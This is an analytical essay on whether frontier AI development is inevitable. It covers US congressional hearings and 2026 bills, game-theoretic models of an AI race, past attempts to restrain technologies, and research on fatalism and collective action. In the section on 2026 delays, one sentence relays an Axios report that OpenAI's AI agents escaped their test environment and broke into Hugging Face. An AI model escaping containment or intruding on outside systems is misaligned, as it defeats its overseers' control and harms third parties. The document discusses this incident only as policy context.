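Leach also sees a contradiction in industry witnesses calling AI unstoppable while warning that strict rules would hold it back. The two claims can be consistent if rules would slow American companies but not foreign ones, which is roughly Amodei's position. They are harder to reconcile for anyone who thinks no government can affect the pace of AI development.

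The most striking sign of deference came at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, after Altman proposed federal safety standards for AI and independent audits of AI companies. Fox News reported that Senator John Kennedy asked him, "Would you be qualified, if we promulgated those rules, to administer those rules?" Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

Kennedy was asking the head of a company whether he would like to regulate his own industry. Altman presumably understood the technology better than most candidates, so the question makes sense if expertise is all that matters, but much less sense if a regulator also needs to be independent. But Kennedy may have been testing Altman or joking, and Altman also faced questions about how much money he made, which suggests some interest in his motives.

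Other senators were less deferential. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the same hearing shows Lindsey Graham pressing for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI tools, like the one that licenses nuclear power plants. Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not think one was necessary, and Graham told her he couldn't understand why. He agreed with one executive and argued with another, so his support for an agency doesn't show that he was deferring to the industry.

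Studies of hearings can show whom senators invited and which ideas both sides expressed, but not that senators believed something because an executive had said it. Leach gives representative quotations but does not count how often senators accepted or challenged the claim that AI development is inevitable. A better test of deference would be whether lawmakers changed their positions when executives changed theirs.

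Executives did change their position on regulation. In May 2025, Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and two other technology executives urged a Senate committee to take a hands-off approach to AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Leading Republicans, including Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, echoed many of their views. These Republicans may have been deferring to the executives, but they had their own reasons to oppose regulation.

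### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions |
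|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies; developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

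The SAFE AI Act is the furthest from Blumenthal's position in 2023. He doubted that a pause would happen, whereas its drafters want to give the government the power to control how fast AI improves. They must think this is at least possible, or they would have no reason to write it into a bill. All three proposals also include the power to block a dangerous model, which makes little sense if governments can't affect what companies do.

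The proposals also conflict with the hands-off approach that executives requested in 2025, which is some evidence that the sponsors were not just following the industry. The evidence is weaker because some executives had changed their views by late 2026 and were also proposing to slow down.

The bills are weaker evidence about Congress as a whole, since none had become law and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer. Most of the act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, which is a long time if Altman and Amodei are right about how soon superintelligence could arrive.

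## Is the development of more powerful AI inevitable?

If governments and companies carry on as they are, somebody will almost certainly build more powerful AI. But that is a prediction about what people will choose, and the development of more powerful AI would be inevitable only if their choices made no difference.

### Competition, money and falling costs

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how a technology could spread even if hardly anyone wanted it to. Firms and states adopt different technologies for many reasons. Some make their owners richer or better at fighting. Those owners then take customers or territory from others, who must copy them or decline. After enough rounds of this, the technologies that bring power are everywhere. As in natural selection, nobody has to intend the result. Dafoe called this theory military-economic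 adaptationism.

Japan's history fits the theory. Its rulers cut off most foreign contact in the 1630s, and for two centuries the country managed without steamships or modern artillery. American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854. About fifty years later, Japan defeated Russia with a modern navy.

Dafoe thought that competition explains broad trends over long periods better than it explains particular machines. For example, the design of bicycles did not decide wars between countries, so makers and riders were free to argue about it.

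Competition seems to favour developing frontier AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year, or roughly a fifth of world output. Governments also fear what a rival could do with it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

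Restraint is also harder when there are many competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 projects in 37 countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. If each project had a 95 percent chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all 72 would do so is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5 percent. The outcome for everyone would depend on the least cautious project. But very few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model. With five serious competitors, the chance that all would hold back rises to about 77 percent.

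The number of serious competitors could grow as training gets cheaper. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today, and better algorithms and chips cut the cost of training an equally capable one by two-thirds each year. After five years it would cost about $4 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky making this argument. He thinks if every leading company held back, they would only delay the point when somebody weaker could build the same thing. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they too expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

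### Restraint as an ordinary choice

In Dafoe's mechanism, competition favours technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them, and an AI that escaped its builders' control would not strengthen them. This selection also works by trial and error, but if the first superintelligence killed everyone, no cautious country would survive to benefit from its caution. Competition could still push companies close to building such an AI, since each new model has so far made its owner richer, but it would give a government that understood the danger no reason to build one.

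Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published her essay three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She told people who worried about AI risk but treated slowing AI down as hopeless that people slow down valuable technologies all the time for safety or ethical reasons. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

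She also argued that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin is a poor comparison with AI today, though, because researchers neglected it, which nobody is doing with AI. The vaccine ban is better evidence, because regulators knowingly held back something valuable.

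Grace thought that coordination does not require a world government or heroic self-sacrifice. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because eating it is bad for them. If building superintelligence would kill its builders, spreading accurate information about the danger might deter many of them. It would not stop builders who disagreed about the danger or cared more about a chance at glory, and some executives who accept that the danger is serious are building anyway.

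She suspected that people mistakenly assume that if AI can't be stopped for ever, it can't be delayed at all. Even one extra year would give the world eight billion person-years in which some people could work on safety, governments could change and the public could change its mind. She pointed out how fast opinions had moved in February 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Even if Yudkowsky is right that restraint by the leading companies only delays AI, the delay could still be very valuable.

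### How belief in a race can cause one

Whether a country should race towards superintelligence or hold back depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two countries each make this choice without knowing the other's. Each number measures how good an outcome is for the country making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

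Both countries do best if both hold back, because neither then risks a catastrophe. Racing alone gives a country an advantage over its rival, but at the cost of that risk. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are:

hold back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

race: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Holding back is better if 4p > 1 + 2p, which means p > 1/2.

A government that puts p at 60 percent expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.2 from racing, so it holds back. Suppose its advisers then convince it that nobody can stop AI, and it lowers p to 40 percent. It now expects 1.6 from holding back and 1.8 from racing, so it races. If the rival government reasons the same way, both race and get 1 each. Each can point to the other's behaviour as proof that the race was inevitable, although each could have had 4 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters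 who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt their partner.

Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world. Racing is then worth 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is 1 more than the 4p from restraint, whatever the value of p. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A government does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back, so changing its beliefs about the rival would not change its choice.

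Enforcement could still prevent a race. If racing brought a guaranteed penalty of more than 1, such as sanctions or the loss of chip supplies, both countries would do better to hold back. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 2.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the nuclear arms race as an example of a standard prisoner's dilemma. A country loses 1 point by building weapons, but can take 2 from its rival if it alone has them. It therefore ends up with 1 if only it builds, 0 if neither country builds, −1 if both build, and −2 if only its rival builds. Each country is better off building weapons, whatever the other does. The argument for treating AI differently is that racing might also destroy the winner.

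Abraham and colleagues, who work at the research organisation RAND, calculated how much danger it takes to turn one game into the other. In their model, A is what a country gains by developing AGI first and B is what it gains by coming second. A careful country beats a hasty one with probability x, and haste by either country does damage c to both. Haste pays against a careful rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

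The left side is the expected benefit of a higher chance of winning. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the benefit is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and a stag hunt if c is above 2. In either case, a country that expects its rival to rush will rush too, since the damage will happen anyway. Abraham and colleagues therefore think the countries can cooperate only if each can check what the other is doing.

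Grace made the chance of extinction explicit. In one of her games, a player loses 1 point by building AI, and a lone builder who survives takes 10 points from the other player. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose 10 points. With these numbers, a player gains on average from building alone if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each player does best by copying the other, and above 90 percent neither should ever build.

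With Grace's numbers, Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe would make the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. But Grace chose those numbers for illustration, and they make extinction no worse than defeat by a rival. If extinction is a loss of 100 and defeat is still a loss of 10, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 8 percent, which is less than the low end of Amodei's range. Someone who accepts his odds and thinks extinction is ten times as bad as defeat should therefore see the race as a stag hunt.

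Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a similar result with a more detailed model, in which a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They measured the cost of losing control of AI as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

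| Cost of losing control (value of a safe win = 1) | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, without needing trust |

If the technology is more uncertain, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can be as confident that a sprint would win. Most people would presumably consider human extinction more than twice as bad as victory is good. But the decision depends on how governments see it, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, so the concession is somewhat more credible.

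Their evidence that governments are becoming more worried consists mostly of events from 2023 and 2024, such as the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. They do not mention that American policy later moved towards racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China. In the simplest version of the model, the contest ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Root found that cooperation might become possible once the model included dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

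Bessent's remark would make sense in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games America's best reply is to race if China is certain to race. The two games call for different choices only if China credibly offers to stop. The United States would then do best to accept in a stag hunt, but to pretend to accept and keep building in a prisoner's dilemma.

It therefore matters whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American actors had constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is odd if it thinks nothing matters except winning the race. However, Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie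 Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion and work towards superintelligence. The Chinese government may not share Alibaba's aims, but an American official could reasonably take the plan as a warning. Rendall and colleagues fear that if Americans act as though China is racing, China may feel forced to start.

Some executives seem to have reasoned their way into the race this way. Musk said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and then decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator, according to the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. His company, xAI, became another competitor for everyone else to worry about. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that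 chief executives are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally don't believe anything can. Krueger thinks they are mistaken, because nobody could continue at close to the current pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them.

### Precedents

Past attempts to restrain a technology have had very mixed results.

| Technology | Attempted restraint | Outcome | Value compared with AI's |
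|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Many countries banned it after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 | Stopped so far: no confirmed birth | No military value, tiny market |
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Scientists halted some experiments in July 1974 and agreed safety rules in February 1975 | Delayed: US regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982 | High economic value, some military value |
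| Supersonic airliners | Congress cut off funding for an American one in 1971, and the US banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 | Mostly stopped: Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, with no successor | Low economic value; air forces kept supersonic jets |
| Nuclear power | Several countries cancelled or closed plants after accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 | Delayed and moved: Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China went on building | High economic value, but with substitutes |
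| Nuclear weapons | An American plan for international control failed in 1946; countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 | Not stopped: the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Spread limited to nine countries today | Very high military value, little economic value |
| Soviet biological weapons | The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 | Moved into secret laboratories and expanded, until Russia admitted the programme in 1992 | Doubtful military value, no economic value |

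The two technologies that people came closest to stopping, human cloning and supersonic airliners, are the least like AI. A country that bans cloning babies doesn't give its rivals an advantage. Supersonic airliners were noisy and burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted them, so high costs explain their disappearance at least as well as restraint does. Neither case is much evidence that governments could hold back a technology worth trillions of dollars.

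Recombinant DNA was far more valuable, and scientists still briefly paused some experiments. They had advantages that AI researchers lack. The field was small, and the US government funded much of the work and could attach conditions to its grants. Genentech, the first company founded to sell products of the technology, didn't open until 1976, so no large industry was pressing scientists to continue. AI companies have much more money at stake, but the precedent suggests that a short pause to agree on rules need not ruin a technology.

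Nuclear weapons are the closest match for AI's military value, and their history gives little reason to hope that no country will build superintelligence. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did. But nuclear weapons then spread to fewer countries than pessimists expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The number is smaller even today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections and the protection that the superpowers offered their allies, and partly because making the fuel for a bomb takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Data centres for frontier AI are also hard to hide, but better algorithms may eventually make them unnecessary, whereas there is no similar way to avoid the need for uranium.

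The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best argument against relying on promises. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Ken Alibek, who became the programme's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that the United States had really given up its own biological weapons. It had done so in 1969, but the Soviet scientists kept racing, partly because they did not believe it.

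Abraham and colleagues cite the same treaty as a case in which adversaries recognised a shared danger and restrained themselves. It better illustrates their other point, that restraint requires each side to be able to check on the other. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening war against a country that gets too far ahead.

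None of these technologies combined AI's military and economic value, so a complete and permanent halt to frontier AI would be unprecedented. There are much better precedents for delaying a technology or limiting who has it.

### Delays and chip controls in 2026

Executives themselves began to ask for restraint in 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he did not believe any AI company had solved safety well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, noted that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. A company that wanted enforceable restraint would probably support audits, so OpenAI's lobbying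 is a reason to discount its calls for restraint.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In the two-player example, a company that stops while its rival continues receives 0, so the delay seems to contradict the idea that competition leaves executives no choice.

However, the delay set Anthropic back little, because its smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which is only about 5 to 7 percent of its length. A single company that chooses to slow itself down therefore seems to have little power to slow the field.

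On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI said that stopping was neither possible nor desirable.

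Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that every company accepts. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards improving models through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), which perplexity would not capture well. But he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. By then, the two companies had moved from arguing about whether AI could be limited to arguing about how to limit it.

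Governments have more influence through the supply of chips. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese companies had been using such data centres abroad to get round the limits on importing chips. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot might have reasons to exaggerate. If the forecast is roughly right, one government could halve the rate at which a leading developer releases major models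 by cutting off this access.

Chinese companies could not easily make up the difference at home. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared one of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimated that the Chinese site had about 7 percent of the American site's computing capacity. Comparing two sites doesn't show the gap between the countries' total computing power, but it does weaken the argument that American companies would lose the lead as soon as they slowed down.

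A large lead doesn't end the race by itself. Suppose the leading country in Roussel and colleagues' model would win 88 percent of the time if both countries paused. Their formulas imply that the leader should pause, even if its rival keeps racing, when the harm from losing control would exceed about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. The country behind should keep racing unless that harm would exceed about 3.6 times that value, because a pause by the leader gives it a rare chance to catch up. To pause safely, the leader therefore has to limit what its rival can do in the meantime, through an agreement or chip controls.

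### Which kinds of inevitability are left

The claim that powerful AI is possible is by far the best supported of the five claims people make when they call AI inevitable. AI has kept improving, and nobody has found a reason it should stop at its present level. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible, but it would be unwise to count on it being impossible.

Without an enforceable agreement, competition will very probably produce much more powerful AI. With one, the outcome would depend on how well countries could detect cheating and whether they tightened the rules as training got cheaper. A fixed limit on large data centres would eventually fail for the reason Yudkowsky gave. No one has built a stricter regime yet, though no one has shown that it is impossible.

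The arrival date is much easier to change. Chip rules already affect it, and several bills in Congress or successful local opposition to data centres would too. More powerful AI may still arrive soon, since the delays companies have chosen for themselves are short.

Competition puts pressure on countries and firms to adopt AI, as Dafoe's theory predicts, but they can sometimes resist it. Germany gave up nuclear power without being conquered or falling into poverty, and a country could similarly refuse some uses of AI and accept the disadvantages. The pressure on individuals depends largely on what employers and schools demand, which laws and unions can change.

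Barnett and colleagues' claim that the course of civilisation is already fixed has the least support. France and Germany had access to the same nuclear technology, but France now gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors and Germany gets none. Even if every country ends up with powerful AI, governments will still have to decide who may use it and for what, and who gets the profits.

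## Does believing that an outcome is inevitable make people less willing to act?

Believing that an outcome is inevitable probably makes people less willing to act, but the effect on what they do seems modest. Most of the evidence comes from elections, driving laws and climate change, so it applies to AI only indirectly.

Believing that AI is inevitable could make people passive in two ways. They might talk themselves into liking what they think they can't avoid, or they might go on disliking it but see no point in resisting. Campaigners would need to convince the first group that AI is dangerous, and the second, who already think so, that resistance can work.

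### Rationalization

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the November 2000 US presidential election. Respondents said how desirable it would be if Al Gore or George W. Bush won. Each questionnaire began with one of five forecasts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Gore to a 51–43 win for Bush, supposedly from experts who had called the last four elections to within 1 percent.

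Republicans rated Gore as more desirable when the forecast favoured him, and Bush as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose. Democrats also rated Gore lower as his chances fell, but their ratings of Bush rose so slightly as his chances improved that the increase could have been chance. The 88 people who belonged to neither party showed no such trend. Party loyalty affected the ratings far more than the forecast did.

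Psychologists call this rationalization, adjusting one's opinion of an outcome to make it easier to accept. But the forecasts also showed how other voters felt, so some respondents may simply have copied them. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment with 203 Stanford students. They told each student that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a very large or very small increase or decrease in tuition fees. Students rated a large change more favorably when it seemed more likely, even if it was an increase. Their ratings of small changes showed no such trend. Only about 17 students answered each of the 12 versions of the question.

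In both experiments, the people who rationalized were those with something at stake. If the same is true of AI, people who fear losing their jobs to it would be more likely to rationalize than people who never think about it.

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested whether people's acceptance of an expected event jumps once it happens. She surveyed people shortly before and after three events: a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario, and Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017.

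Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes. In San Francisco, 29 people answered before the ban and 50 the week after, and the later group liked the ban more. In Ontario, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places that the law would cover. The 121 who answered a second survey two days after the law took effect lowered their estimates, as though the law restricted them less than they had first thought, while the 127 who answered it two days before the law took effect did not lower theirs.

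The Trump study is the strongest of the three. Laurin surveyed 621 Americans twice before the inauguration and once in the three days after it. Nearly twice as many became more positive about Trump as became more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the shift appeared even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly on inauguration day. Laurin had published her analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

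Although Trump's opponents came to view him slightly more favorably, millions of people joined the Women's March the day after his inauguration, while Laurin's last survey was under way. None of these experiments measured whether people who rationalized an outcome did less to oppose it.

### Reactance

People sometimes respond to a restriction by wanting what they are about to lose even more, which psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and react against it when they might still escape it.

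In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain liked lower limits more, and students told it was only probable liked them less. The second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often.

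In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, and most also read about a government plan to ban it. Half read about the United States and half about India. Those who read that an American ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than did those who read that an Indian ban was certain. Those who read that officials might still vote down an American ban said that it mattered more to them. Readers of the Indian versions had the same reason to assume that a contested law was a bad one, but they did not respond in the same way, so that assumption probably does not explain the result.

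Some participants read that there was a reasonable chance officials would reject the ban, and others read that the chance was quite small. The two groups reacted about equally strongly. Whether the ban could be rejected at all seemed to matter more than how likely rejection was.

If people respond to AI in this way, someone who sees a 5 percent chance of stopping superintelligence might resist it almost as strongly as someone who sees a 40 percent chance, while someone who sees no chance would accept it. Campaigners might then achieve more by showing people that there is a small chance of stopping it than by describing the danger in greater detail. Laurin and colleagues did not vary how bad the restriction was, so their experiments can't show which approach would work better.

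There are other reasons for caution. In both experiments, any chance of avoiding the law depended on how officials voted. Participants only rated their feelings and had no opportunity to act. Laurin and colleagues also suspected that people would not rationalize something abhorrent, such as a government decree that all marriages be arranged, even if it were certain. Human extinction is presumably abhorrent in this way. People who think it is coming may feel despair, which could make them passive even if they don't rationalize it.

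The 2012 results are also hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which an 80 percent chance of a large increase made students object to it less. That increase was likely but not certain, so it should have provoked reactance. A finding from *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) may explain why it didn't. People responded favourably to a restrictive policy when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare. Students may have seen higher fees as a cost rather than a loss of freedom. Similarly, an employee may not feel that AI restricts her freedom until her manager tells her she has to use it.

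No one seems to have published an exact replication of either the 2002 or the 2012 study, and related research has produced mixed results. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, about 110 people read about an environmental initiative that was either voluntary or mandatory. There were two mandatory versions, one more absolute than the other. Average reactance was 2.13 for the voluntary version and 2.28 and 2.51 for the two mandatory ones, but these differences could have been due to chance.

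Researchers have also begun to doubt some of the theory behind rationalization. Kay and colleagues drew partly on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict and try to make them consistent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes how several laboratories repeated a classic dissonance experiment from 1983 and got results that called long-accepted findings into question. That experiment was quite different from the ones on elections and driving, so the new results don't refute those studies. But two of those studies involved only 76 and 203 students, and small studies in this field have often failed to replicate.

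### Fatalism about climate change

Climate researchers have asked more directly whether people who think a problem is unstoppable do less about it. Mayer and Smith (2019) analysed two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who thought climate change was dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to say they would pay to address it. People who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to do either, and this belief also altered the link between seeing climate change as dangerous and responding to it. Mayer and Smith recommended describing climate change as difficult but solvable.

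The surveys covered many countries, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one culture. But they can't show whether fatalism leads to inaction, since people may also use fatalism as an excuse for not acting. The surveys also measured personal habits and willingness to pay, which are less relevant to AI than protesting or voting because a household can't reduce the risk from superintelligence the way it can cut its own emissions.

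Fatalism doesn't always go with passivity. Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide* reports a survey of 20,000 people in 27 countries, in which a fifth of those under 35 thought it was too late to fix climate change. Older people were less fatalistic. Yet young people started Fridays for Future, the school strike movement that drew huge crowds in 2019. The strikers may not have been the fatalists, since four fifths of those under 35 did not say it was too late, but fatalism among some young people did not stop others from organising.

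To avoid the question of which came first, the belief or the unwillingness to act, an experiment could randomly assign people to read texts meant to change their beliefs. *Wired to fail?* (2026), a talk scheduled for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, describes such an experiment. Participants read a text about successful climate campaigns, an unrelated text, or a text promoting the popular theory that evolution left humans unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. The researchers then measure fatalism, belief in collective action, support for climate policies and what people intend to do. The abstract gives no results.

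The results could matter to AI campaigners, who often explain public passivity in much the same way. PauseAI, for example, says that people have no instinctive fear of software. If hearing such explanations makes people more passive, campaigners who repeat them may be adding to the problem.

### Collective efficacy

Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can bring about the change it wants. It matters more here than people's confidence in themselves, because people don't expect to stop the development of AI alone. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable lacks collective efficacy on this issue, at least if she wants development to stop.

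*Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined the results of 182 samples to find out what predicts protest. Protest correlated about equally with efficacy (.34), a sense of injustice (.35) and identity (.38). Identity here means how strongly people feel they belong to the affected group or to a movement.

However, "protest" in many of these studies meant approving of a protest or intending to join one. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) updated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people, and added a fourth motive, morality. They compared studies of attitudes and intentions with studies of behaviour, some of which was self-reported.

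| Motive | Average correlation in 2008 | Attitudes and intentions in 2021 | Behaviour in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | .34 | .40 | .24 |
| Injustice | .35 | .39 | .25 |
| Identity | .38 | .43 | .30 |
| Morality | not studied | .36 | .35 |

Squaring the correlations shows that efficacy accounts for about 16 percent of the differences between people in what they say about protest, but only about 6 percent of the differences in what they do. A survey that measured only willingness to act would therefore overstate the importance of belief in inevitability.

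Some of that 6 percent may reflect the reverse effect, since marching may make people more confident that marching works. Van Zomeren and colleagues checked for this by separating out studies that changed people's sense of efficacy or measured it before they acted. The average correlation in those studies was .36, the same as in the others. This is good evidence that a sense of efficacy has some effect on action, though the later analysis found only seven results of this kind.

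The other motives could remain even if someone lost all hope. A person who thinks AI is unstoppable can still be angry at the companies, feel part of a movement against them, or believe she has a duty to object. A sense of duty doesn't depend on the odds of success, and some activists protest even though they expect to lose. Morality predicts behaviour as well as it predicts intentions, though the figure for behaviour rests on only ten results.

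The 2008 analysis covered only groups protesting against a disadvantage of their own, such as students facing higher fees. The 2021 update also covered people from advantaged groups who acted in solidarity with a disadvantaged one. AI risk doesn't fit either case well, because it threatens everyone and so gives people no obvious group to identify with. Van Zomeren and colleagues argue that people can form a new identity in response to an event, and campaigners might encourage this among workers, artists or parents. Until such an identity forms, campaigners may have to rely more than other movements have on people's moral convictions and their belief that acting together can work.

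### One person's share

Believing that a group can make a difference doesn't give any one person much reason to join it. Suppose a march of 100,000 people would raise the chance of a law to slow AI by 10 percentage points. If everyone contributes equally, each marcher raises it by one in a million. If a woman would pay $10,000 to see the law passed, her own contribution is worth one cent to her. That is less than her bus fare, so she could be completely convinced that the march will help and still stay at home.

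She has a stronger reason to act if she cares about other people as much as herself. If the law would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, her share is worth 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.000001 = 80 lives on average. The figures are invented, but the example illustrates that having a tiny share in the result justifies staying at home only if the stakes are also fairly small or she mostly cares about herself.

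Confidence that others will act can also encourage free riding, or leaving the work to them. Perino (2023), in *Insights from Recent Survey-Based Experiments*, summarised a study of the global climate strike on 20 September 2019. Two weeks before the strike, the researchers recruited 1,510 potential protesters in Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne and Munich and asked them how many of the others they expected to take part. After the strike, the researchers asked them who had gone.

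People who expected more of the others to join the protest were more likely to join themselves. But when the researchers gave randomly chosen participants information that changed their expectations, each extra percentage point of expected participation lowered a person's own chance of joining by 0.67 percentage points on average. The simple correlation was probably misleading because keen protesters tend to assume that others are keen too. Surveys linking fatalism to inaction could mislead in a similar way.

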